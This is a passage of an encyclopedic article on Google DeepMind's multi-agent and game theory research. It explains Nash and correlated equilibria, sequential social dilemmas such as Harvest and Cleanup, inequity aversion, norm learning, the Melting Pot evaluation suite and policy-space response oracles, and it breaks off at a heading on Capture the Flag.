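# Multi-agent and game theory research at Google DeepMind

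## The groups, their questions and the basic concepts

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014, with its own research division, Google Brain. Since about 2017, several teams there have studied multi-agent systems, in which two or more decision-makers act and the result for each depends on what the others do. The decision-makers can be programs, people or a mixture. The research combines game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choice, with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It has led to programs that play StarCraft and Stratego, rules for sharing money among groups of people, and simulated societies whose members run on language models.

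### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a rule that gives every player a reward for each combination of actions. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer to free each one for testifying against the other, but only if the other stays silent. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) sets the prison terms, in years, as follows.

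| | B stays silent | B testifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stays silent** | A serves 1, B serves 1 | A serves 3, B goes free |
| **A testifies** | A goes free, B serves 3 | A serves 2, B serves 2 |

Testifying is better for A whatever B does. If B keeps silent, A goes free instead of serving one year, and if B testifies, A serves two years instead of three. The same holds for B. So both testify and serve two years each, though they would have served only one year each if both had kept silent.

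That outcome is a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the field's textbook, write the condition as an inequality. Let π be the whole set of strategies, πᵢ the strategy of player i, π₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else, and Uᵢ the reward that player i can expect. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if

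Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π)

for every player i and every alternative strategy π′ᵢ. A strategy that does as well as possible against fixed opponents is a best response, so in equilibrium everyone plays a best response to everyone else. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise.

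Rock-paper-scissors shows why randomising matters. It is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A player who always throws rock loses a point every round to an opponent who always throws paper. A strategy's exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent can win against it on average. Throwing all three with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, because no reply earns more than zero on average, and when both players do this they are at the game's only Nash equilibrium. In any two-player zero-sum game, a player can announce an equilibrium strategy in advance without lowering the average result it guarantees. An equilibrium strategy is therefore a clear target for researchers who want to build a strong player.

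The goal is less clear in a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is mixed-motive, since both suspects prefer mutual silence to mutual testimony. It is also a social dilemma, because each player faces a temptation that leaves everyone worse off if all give in to it. Its equilibrium, mutual testimony, is easy to find but worse for both suspects than mutual silence.

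Other mixed-motive games have several equilibria, and choosing among them is a problem in its own right. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can stay on course or swerve. Albrecht and colleagues give each driver a payoff of 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The game has three equilibria. One favours the first driver and another favours the second. In the third, each driver stays on course with probability one third and gets about 4.7 on average. If each driver acts on the equilibrium that favours them, both stay on course and crash.

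In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann proposed the correlated equilibrium, which gets around part of this problem. A trusted device draws an outcome and tells each player only that player's own action. Suppose the device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal probability. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or stay, so obeying is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A driver told to stay knows the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and the average payoff rises to 5 for each. Much of DeepMind's later work on games with several players uses correlated equilibria for this reason.

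### Why a second learner makes learning harder

In reinforcement learning an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new observation. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it has observed. Training changes the policy so that the total reward over time goes up. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. When the agent takes that action, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it corrects the estimate:

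Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the value the agent now has reason to expect and the value it expected before. The factor α sets how far the estimate moves at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Under suitable conditions, these corrections lead to the best policy for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules.

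When a second agent learns in the same way, the simplest arrangement is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own copy of the algorithm and treats the other as part of its environment. The result of an action then depends on what the other agent does, and the other agent keeps revising its policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that often meets rock shifts towards paper; its opponent then learns to play scissors, and the agent has to change again. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it means that the usual proofs of convergence no longer apply. Albrecht and colleagues note that every known convergence guarantee for several learners covers only restricted settings, in some cases just two players with two actions each. They also report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), who found that idealised Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma can behave chaotically,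 never converging, and still get a higher average payoff than the equilibrium would give them.

A central learner that chooses every player's actions doesn't face opponents whose behaviour keeps changing, but the number of joint actions multiplies with each added player. With three robots that have six actions each, it must choose among 216 joint actions at every step. Albrecht and colleagues trained two simulated robots to collect items on a grid. Independent learners, each exploring six actions, learned the task sooner than a central learner exploring 36 joint actions, although both ended with the same optimal 13-step plan. Central control also needs a single reward to maximise, and when players' interests conflict, there may be no way to merge their rewards that leads to an equilibrium. It also requires a common controller, which cars from different owners don't have.

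In two-player zero-sum games, an opponent that keeps changing can be an advantage. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. DeepMind developed its best-known game programs from this idea.

### The Game Theory & Multi-Agent team

Karl Tuyls, a computer scientist with a long record in evolutionary game theory, led DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team as a research director, according to a conference biography, Supernova's *Karl Tuyls*. The fullest statement of the team's purpose is *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022), an overview by 27 of its members, including Tuyls. Gemp and colleagues wrote that the group's signature aim was to use DeepMind's resources and expertise in deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks,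 to explore multi-agent systems in complex environments. They were writing for fellow academics, in a special issue of the journal *AI Communications* on British multi-agent research, and gave theSCIENTIFIC aim of understanding multi-agent problems better.

They sorted those problems along seven axes. The examples in the right-hand column come from the team's own projects.

| Axis | Range | Example |
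| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of players | two, more than two, many, infinite | routing a whole city's traffic |
| Who plays | agents, or agents with humans | a cooking game with human partners |
| Payoffs | competitive, mixed-motive, cooperative | a public fund that tempts people to free-ride |
| States | discrete or continuous | humanoid footballers in a physics simulator |
| Time | one-shot, repeated, extensive-form (a sequence of moves), infinite | the board game Diplomacy |
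| Observability | perfect or imperfect information | games with hidden cards or pieces |
| Inspiration | game theory, evolution, sociology | how groups come to hold norms |

The team divided its work mostly by the payoffs and number of players in a game. In two-player zero-sum games, Gemp and colleagues wrote, researchers widely accept the Nash equilibrium as the right solution, and the remaining problem is computing it when the game is very large or players have incomplete information. With more players or mixed motives, it is "less clear what optimal play entails". For these games, the team studied other solution concepts, such as correlated equilibria, and trained agents in particular social skills, such as forming teams, negotiating, working with strangers and adapting to norms. No theorem supports the choice of these skills, but agents seem to need them wherever equilibrium theory gives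 no full answer.

Game theorists use mean field games to model very large crowds of interchangeable players. A mean field game assumes infinitely many players, which simplifies the problem in some ways because each agent can respond to the distribution of the crowd as a whole instead of tracking individuals. Under certain structural conditions, its equilibrium approximates that of the real, finite game, with an error that vanishes as the crowd grows.

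The team also worked on mechanism design, choosing the rules of a game so that the players' own choices lead to a wanted outcome, and on how to rank players when everyone beats somebody, as in rock-paper-scissors. In EigenGame, Gemp and others turned a routine calculation in data analysis, finding the directions along which a dataset varies most, into a game. Each player controls one direction and earns a reward for the variation it captures, minus a penalty for pointing the same way as other players. The game's equilibrium solves the original problem, and many computers can share the work because it is already divided among the players. Another project outlined an automated assistant for football coaches that would combine video analysis with game theory.

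The overview is a team's account of its own work, and most of its results are successes, but it includes some failures. For instance, in simple models of economic competition, independent learners did not discover alliances that would have benefited them until the researchers gave them a way to make contracts.

### The other groups

Joel Leibo and his collaborators approached the subject from social science. Leibo joined DeepMind as an intern in 2010 and full time in 2013. The 2017 post that described the Prisoner's Dilemma above was about how and when selfish agents cooperate. It replaced the one-off choice between two options with simulated worlds where agents must learn how to cooperate. In *Multiagent Artificial General Intelligence*, a seminar in Berlin, Leibo (2023) described the programme as "reverse engineering human cooperation" to build its principles into societies of machines.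 His group tended to start with something people manage to do and ask what an agent would need in order to do it too, whereas Tuyls's team often started with an equilibrium and looked for an algorithm to reach it.

The game-playing teams had the more concrete goal of beating the best humans. Their largest multi-agent project was AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead it, later co-led Google's Gemini models, according to The Decoder. Wojciech Czarnecki worked on both AlphaStar and agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams in the video game Quake III Arena, according to a 2026 Fortune article about his move to a start-up.

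Tim Rocktäschel came from Facebook's AI laboratory to lead the open-endedness team in May 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence* (Rocktäschel, 2024) defines the field as the attempt to create an AI that can "endlessly improve and expand its capabilities", partly by having agents set their own problems. Other agents matter here because the task changes as they improve, which provides an endless supply of new problems.

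In 2017, DeepMind announced its first research laboratory outside Britain, in Edmonton, Canada. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, led the group, with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. All three were professors at the University of Alberta. The group had a strong background in poker research, and six more researchers who joined them had co-written the paper on DeepStack, a poker program. Poker is the classic game of imperfect information. Players who cannot see an opponent's cards have to consider every hand the opponent might hold, and have to randomise their play to avoid revealing their own hand, so the search methods that work for chess need fundamental changes.

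Experiments with human participants span these groups. Gemp and colleagues described two. In one, agents trained with a varied set of artificial partners and no human data then played the cooking game Overcooked with people. In the other, a system learned to propose rules for sharing out money in an investment game, and participants consistently preferred its rules to the alternatives. Raphael Koster, a leading figure in the work with human groups, also co-wrote the paper on *Melting Pot*, a set of test scenarios for social behaviour in agents (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021).

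That author list shows how loose the boundaries were, so it is safer to think of the six groups as a shared pool of people with several interests than as separate departments. Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán was on it and on the 2022 overview by Tuyls's team, while Alexander Vezhnevets and John Agapiou had worked on AlphaStar. The groups mixed from the start. ML Anthology's *Tuyls, Karl* lists two papers from 2017, one with Leibo on shared resources and one on game-theoretic training with Marc Lanctot and David Silver, who later worked on AlphaStar. Thore Graepel was an author of both. He had worked on the Go program AlphaGo and, according to an undated biography, CogX's *Thore Graepel*, led the multi-agent research team. From Edmonton, Bowling, Martin Schmid and Neil Burch wrote papers with Lanctot, Tuyls and Julien Pérolat between 2018 and 2021. The bibliography dblp lists Tuyls and three others from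 the overview with Rocktäschel on a 2023 paper about agents that adapt to new tasks as fast as people do.

### Gemini and alignment

Researchers in this pool had considerable freedom. In DeepMind's *Realising scientists are the real superheroes* (2022), Duéñez-Guzmán recalled pitching an idea about the origins of discrimination to colleagues from psychology, ethics and machine learning, and building a research programme from it. Within a year of that interview, DeepMind had merged with Google Brain, and Gemini, Google's family of large language models, became the new laboratory's priority. By 2026, The Next Web was quoting Pushmeet Kohli, a research vice-president, as saying that "the strategy has evolved" from setting teams on grand challenges towards systems built on Gemini. One of the two questions that run through the history of the multi-agent groups is what became of them under that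 strategy. The groups did not disappear entirely. *Ryan Faulkner*, the home page of a research engineer, includes work from 2026 and still places him in a Google DeepMind group under Leibo.

The other question is whether their work helps with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Gemp and colleagues said that cooperation between AI agents and their peers, human or artificial, was a key part of their motivation. They linked it to cooperative AI, a field that studies how such agents can understand one another, communicate, make credible promises and sustain shared rules. Graepel co-wrote two of the field's founding papers, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a reason to think that cooperation and alignment are connected. If an AI agent acted for each prisoner and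 faithfully sought the shortest sentence for its own client, both clients would still serve two years. Safety researchers disagree about whether this makes research on cooperation a part of alignment or a separate problem that begins once alignment is solved.

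## Social dilemmas in simulated worlds

Four numbers describe a social dilemma between two players. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when it meets these conditions:

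- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S, so players can't do better by taking turns to exploit each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

When T > R, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, a motive called greed. When P > S, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, a motive called fear. Three classic games combine these motives differently.

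| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

The suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma have both motives to defect. With these payoffs, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator (greed) and 1 instead of 0 against a defector (fear). In the Stag Hunt, two hunters need each other to bring down a stag. Neither gains by betraying a willing partner, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate.

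### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single move, but fishing crews who want to spare a fishery have to learn how to fish and how much to leave, while watching what the other crews seem to be doing. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They trained agents under different conditions, sorted the resulting policies into cooperators and defectors, and played them against each other. The average total rewards from these matches gave the values of R, P, S and T. If the values meet the conditions above, the simulated world is a sequential social dilemma.

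In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid collecting apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice disappears for a while. Firing earns no points, so it helps an agent only by letting it collect apples alone while its rival is gone. Each agent learned independently, using a neural network to estimate its Q-values.

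After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often in worlds where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. Where apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive agents each get some time alone with the apples because they keep knocking each other out, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no such time.

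In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close. Raising this bonus or widening the distance led to more joint captures. Some pairs learned to meet first and hunt together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. A payoff table can't show this difference, because both games can produce the table of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

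So greater ability doesn't make agents cooperative or uncooperative in general. The evidence comes from two small games and very small networks, which had two layers of 32 units by default. Leibo and colleagues also limited their claims to behaviour that arises from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

### Harvest, Cleanup and the commons

Larger groups face the problem of shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) modeled this problem in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, using a game that later papers call Harvest. Agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples are around it, and a 1% chance if there are one or two. If there are none, it can't grow an apple until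 the game resets. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if everyone does, the apples run out. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another player for 25 steps.

One agent's score says little about how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures:

- **Efficiency** is the group's total reward per time step.
- **Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same.
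- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. It falls if they strip the trees early.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out after a hit.

For agents with rewards R₁ to R_N, equality is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

If two agents earn 10 and 2, the differences add up to 16, counting each pair in both directions. The denominator is 2 × 2 × 12 = 48, so equality is 1 − 16/48, or about 0.67.

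Training went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, agents wandered and picked apples as they came across them, and the stock stayed healthy. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the map so fast that, at the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned that shooting a competitor left more apples for themselves. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment.

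Excluding others is a solution of sorts, though no agent learned restraint for the group's sake. When Perolat and colleagues gave only one of twelve agents a beam, it took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the resource ran out across most of the rest of the map. When every agent had a beam, inequality rose on maps with walled regions that had a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time.

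Human communities often manage shared resources better than these agents do. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without privatising them or handing them to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that long-lasting arrangements tend to have clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and rules that fit local conditions. The people bound by the rules can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and disputes can be settled cheaply. Outside authorities respect the community's right to organise, and large systems are organised in nested layers. The agents in Harvest found crude versions of boundaries and force, but they had no way to agree on a rule. Perolat and colleagues note that people bargain, build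 consensus and appeal to officials, none of which the agents in their model can do.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup, a game that requires work rather than the restraint needed in Harvest. Five agents collect apples in a field whose water comes from a polluted source. Waste keeps building up, and above a certain level no apples grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent earns anything until one of them cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does better if the others do it. Ordinary self-interested learners did badly in both games.

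### Aversion to inequality

One remedy is to train every agent on the group's total reward, but this can produce lazy agents that live off their teammates' work. It also skips the question that interested Hughes and colleagues, which was how cooperation can arise among separate individuals. They turned to a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people in experiments give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. With N players, player i's utility is

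Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other players. The weight α sets how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Hughes and colleagues call these simplified models of envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

An agent that dislikes being behind strongly enough can benefit from costly punishment. Suppose two players earn 10 and 2. The richer one has a utility of 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.6, and the poorer one 2 − 5 × 8 = −38. In these games an agent can pay 1 point to fine another 50. If the poorer player does so, its reward falls to 1 and the other player's falls to −40. The poorer player is now ahead by 41, and its utility rises to 1 − 0.05 × 41 = −1.05.

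Because two agents in a game with many steps may earn their rewards at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two settled into regular cleaning, since cleaning creates apples for the others and so closes the gap in rewards. Envy didn't help there, because punishing a free-rider doesn't make cleaning itself more attractive. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt. A single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable by fining greedy pickers, though the group lost large amounts of reward to fines. When the researchers delayed the extra guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that it works as an early warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

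The method sustains cooperation only if nearly everyone in the group is guilty, because guilty agents are easy to exploit. It also requires every agent to see everyone else's rewards, which is simple in a simulation, but rival companies' cars wouldn't share them. The results also depend on the weights. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma under both the original payoffs and a rescaled version. The paper proposes an alternative in which neighbours send each other their rewards and adjust them by the differences, which keeps the incentive to cooperate when all payoffs shift or change scale.

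Comparing raw outcomes can mislead inequity-averse agents when players are unequal. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) start with the usual prison terms but give the second suspect a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first suspect stays silent and the second testifies, they serve three and five years. The first suspect has been betrayed but, if inequity-averse, would feel guilty for serving less time. Demir and colleagues instead score each player's result relative to the worst and best outcomes open to that player. Three years is the worst outcome for the first suspect, so it scores 0, and five years is the best for the second, so it scores 1. They also give more weight to agents with more impact on the environment, and let agents compare themselves only with those they can observe. In unequal versions of the simulated dilemmas,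 their agents learned to cooperate faster than agents using the older methods.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed the need for agents to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then uses that predictor to estimate the reward it would get in the others' place. In Cleanup and in a game where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever that lets others escape, this worked as well as access to the true rewards. In Harvest, agents with the true rewards collected more in total, but nearly all the extra went to one agent. The method still gives each agent the others' observations and actions during training, and it is most accurate when all agents value the same things.

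### Influence as a reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a motive that has nothing to do with fairness. An agent earns a bonus whenever its action changes what another agent does. To work this out, agent k compares agent j's actual behaviour with how j would have behaved, on average, had k acted differently:

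cₖ = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The first term in the brackets gives the probabilities of j's actions after k's actual move, and the second gives their average over all the moves k might have made. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If j goes left half the time on average but 90% of the time after k's move, k earns about 0.37. If the move makes no difference to j, k earns nothing.

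Training agents to influence one another led to a simple form of communication. In one Cleanup run, the influencing agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside its own view. Influence-trained agents beat the best collective scores of Hughes and colleagues in both games, without seeing one another's rewards. In the basic version, each agent needed access to the others' policies, but in a later version each agent instead learned its own model of how the others behave.

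The scores need careful interpretation because they come from the best training settings Jaques and colleagues found, and the Harvest scores leave out runs where one agent never learned to pick apples. Such runs score well because one fewer agent is picking apples. The same paper also tested agents that valued the others' rewards alongside their own. These agents reached high total rewards, but the rewards could be shared very unfairly. In every Cleanup solution that scored above 20, at least one agent failed to earn a positive reward.

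A more basic objection is that influence can be harmful. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that agents are rewarded for affecting others whether or not anybody benefits. An agent could earn the reward by blocking another's path. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that rewarding influence through messages alone is safer, since listeners can ignore messages that don't help them. That argument relies on repeated contact, because a speaker who meets a listener only once can mislead them without losing their attention in later encounters.

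### Learning norms from punishment

Agents in these games can punish each other, but each decides for itself what deserves punishment. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a way to develop shared standards in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Every agent sees a public record of who punished whom, in what situation, and when agents could have punished but didn't. It uses this record to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent then gets a bonus for punishing behaviour when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing anything else.

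Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in games where agents must also agree on a goal. In one game, red, green and blue berries grow in a field, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. All the agents gain if they plant a single colour, but half prefer red and half prefer green. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and turns grey after eating, so others can spot free-riders. Small patterns in who punished whom grew into norms. Groups moved towards a single colour and earned more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. The total number of punishments didn't fall, so the gain came from a change in who was punished.

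Some groups settled on a bad norm, planting blue berries that no agent preferred, because agents had by chance planted blue early on and punished those who didn't. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this realistic, since human societies also keep arbitrary or harmful customs. The method depends on everyone agreeing which acts count as punishment. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but they earned less than agents with a record of every punishment. The agents are closer to Ostrom's communities than those in Harvest were, because they have monitoring and penalties that grow for a second offence, but they still can't discuss or repeal a norm.

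The researchers also had to stop updating the classifiers partway through training. Without this step, collective reward rose sharply early on and then collapsed. This may be because once a bad behaviour disappears, the classifier no longer receives examples of it and stops labelling it as something the group disapproves of.

Cooperation can also break down for reasons unrelated to incentives. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) continued training agents that already cooperated, including a pair in a small version of Cleanup. Many agents have one part that chooses actions and another that predicts rewards, and the two often share layers of a network. Hao and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a constant, which leaves the game's incentives unchanged but makes the prediction errors larger. With shared layers, cooperation became more fragile as the constant grew.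 When the researchers stopped the prediction errors from changing those layers, cooperation almost always survived. The effect depended on the training algorithm, and with some settings cooperation collapsed even in agents with no reward predictor. Agents that cooperate at the end of a training run may therefore stop if training continues.

### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

Most of these experiments tested agents with the partners they had trained with, and such agents may do well only because they have adapted to each other's habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in a game called a substrate, then test it in the same game with a background population it has never met. Each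 pairing of a substrate with a background population is a scenario, and the first version had more than 80 of them, for between two and sixteen players. Writing new test worlds by hand is slow, but here trained agents supply much of the variety, because each new set of partners creates a new problem.

In resident scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and must deal with a few unfamiliar agents. In visitor scenarios, they are the minority and often have to learn the conventions of the existing group. A third type fills the game with copies of a single agent to test what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. An agent that never cleans can do well in Cleanup as long as others clean, but a group of its copies gets no apples.

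The main score is the average reward of the focal agents. The same tests can measure how the background agents fare, and Leibo and colleagues suggest using this to detect harm that trained agents might do to people around them. Focal agents have to be generalists because the test draws each one at random and the training algorithm can't assign them fixed roles.

Agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with new social situations than agents trained on their own. Hughes and colleagues had warned in 2018 that agents trained on a shared reward become too closely fitted to their particular partners, which can leave a group that seems highly cooperative in training poorly prepared for unfamiliar agents.

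Melting Pot 2.0, released in 2022, expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. In 2023 the NeurIPS machine learning conference hosted a Melting Pot contest that drew over 600 participants. Several entries beat the organisers' baseline agents, showing that standard training methods could be improved. A contest the following year applied the same kind of test to language-model agents, using DeepMind's Concordia software.

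An agent can deal with an unfamiliar opponent by working out during the game what kind of player it is. In 2026, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, which is outside Google DeepMind, studied this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They trained sequence models, networks that read the history of a game and predict what comes next, against many different opponents. The agents learned to infer from the early rounds whom they were facing and to adjust their play without any change to their networks, an ability called in-context learning.

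A partner can extort an agent that adapts in this way by making cooperation just worthwhile for it while keeping the larger share. But when both players adapt, each can extort the other, and in the experiments this led them to cooperate. Unlike the agents of Hughes and colleagues, these agents needed neither a built-in concern for fairness nor access to their partner's rewards. They did need to train against a wide variety of opponents.

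## Training agents against populations of opponents

Variety among opponents matters just as much in zero-sum games, where self-play can cycle through the same strategies if an agent trains only against its own latest version. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors agent always throws rock. The best reply is paper, so the second version always throws paper. The third throws scissors, and the fourth throws rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every round, so a chart of those wins would show constant progress, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

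Fictitious play, a method from 1951, avoids this by training each new version against all the earlier ones, drawn with equal probability. The second version throws paper, as before. The third faces rock half the time and paper half the time. Against that mix, paper earns 0.5 points a round on average, scissors earns 0 and rock loses 0.5, so the third version throws paper too. Scissors becomes the best reply only once paper makes up enough of the collection. As the collection grows, the three throws approach equal shares, which is the game's equilibrium. Any single version is still easy to beat, so the finished player is the whole collection, with one version drawn at random for each game.

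### Policy-space response oracles

Rock-paper-scissors has three strategies, but a video game has far too many to list. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by treating whole trained policies as the moves of a smaller game. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

1. Play the existing policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
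2. Solve the table for a mixture, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture, so that it approximates a best response.
4. Add the new policy to the collection and go back to step 1.

Step 3 trains a policy π to maximise its average payoff u(π, π′) against opponents π′ drawn from the mixture σ. The opponents stay fixed while the new agent trains, so it doesn't face the moving-target problem that independent learners do.

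In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with only rock, the first mixture is 100% rock and the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so after paper is added, the next mixture is 100% paper and the best response is scissors. With all three strategies in the collection, the mixture is one third of each, which is the equilibrium of the full game, so the search ends. This is a worst case because the method had to find every strategy in the game. In many larger games, an equilibrium uses only a small part of the available strategies.

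Several older methods turn out to be versions of PSRO that differ only in the mixture.

| The new agent trains against | Method |
| --- | --- |
| the opponent's current policy, which is still learning | independent learning |
| the opponent's latest finished policy | iterated best response |
| all finished policies equally | fictitious play |
| an equilibrium mixture of finished policies | double oracle |

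Lanctot and colleagues wanted agents that could play well against any opponent. An agent trained only against an equilibrium mixture never trains against the policies that the mixture leaves out, and may play badly against them. They therefore gave every policy a minimum probability in the mixture. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, that minimum is 0.4/10, or 4%.

The payoff table grows quickly as policies are added. With three players and ten policies each, it has 1,000 entries. Every new agent also has to relearn the basics of the game. A parallel version of PSRO trains a fixed number of levels at the same time and doesn't store the table, but it is somewhat less accurate.

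The researchers tested the parallel version of PSRO in laser tag, where agents on a small grid score by hitting each other with a beam. They first trained several pairs of independent learners, differing only in their random seeds, and then swapped partners between pairs. With new partners, the agents' combined reward fell by 34.2% on the easiest map and 71.7% on the hardest. For agents trained with parallel PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. On the hardest map, these agents scored slightly less than independent learners when both kept their training partners (18.7 against 20.2), but nearly three times as much when both had new ones (15.9 against 5.7). In a version of Gathering without the beam, swapping partners made almost no difference, presumably because the agents had little need to coordinate.

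In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, PSRO improved faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play and won more from weak, fixed opponents, but it ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this exploitability to PSRO picking one whole policy before a game starts, while fictitious play learns an average strategy for each situation, which helps late in a hand.

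### Capture the Flag

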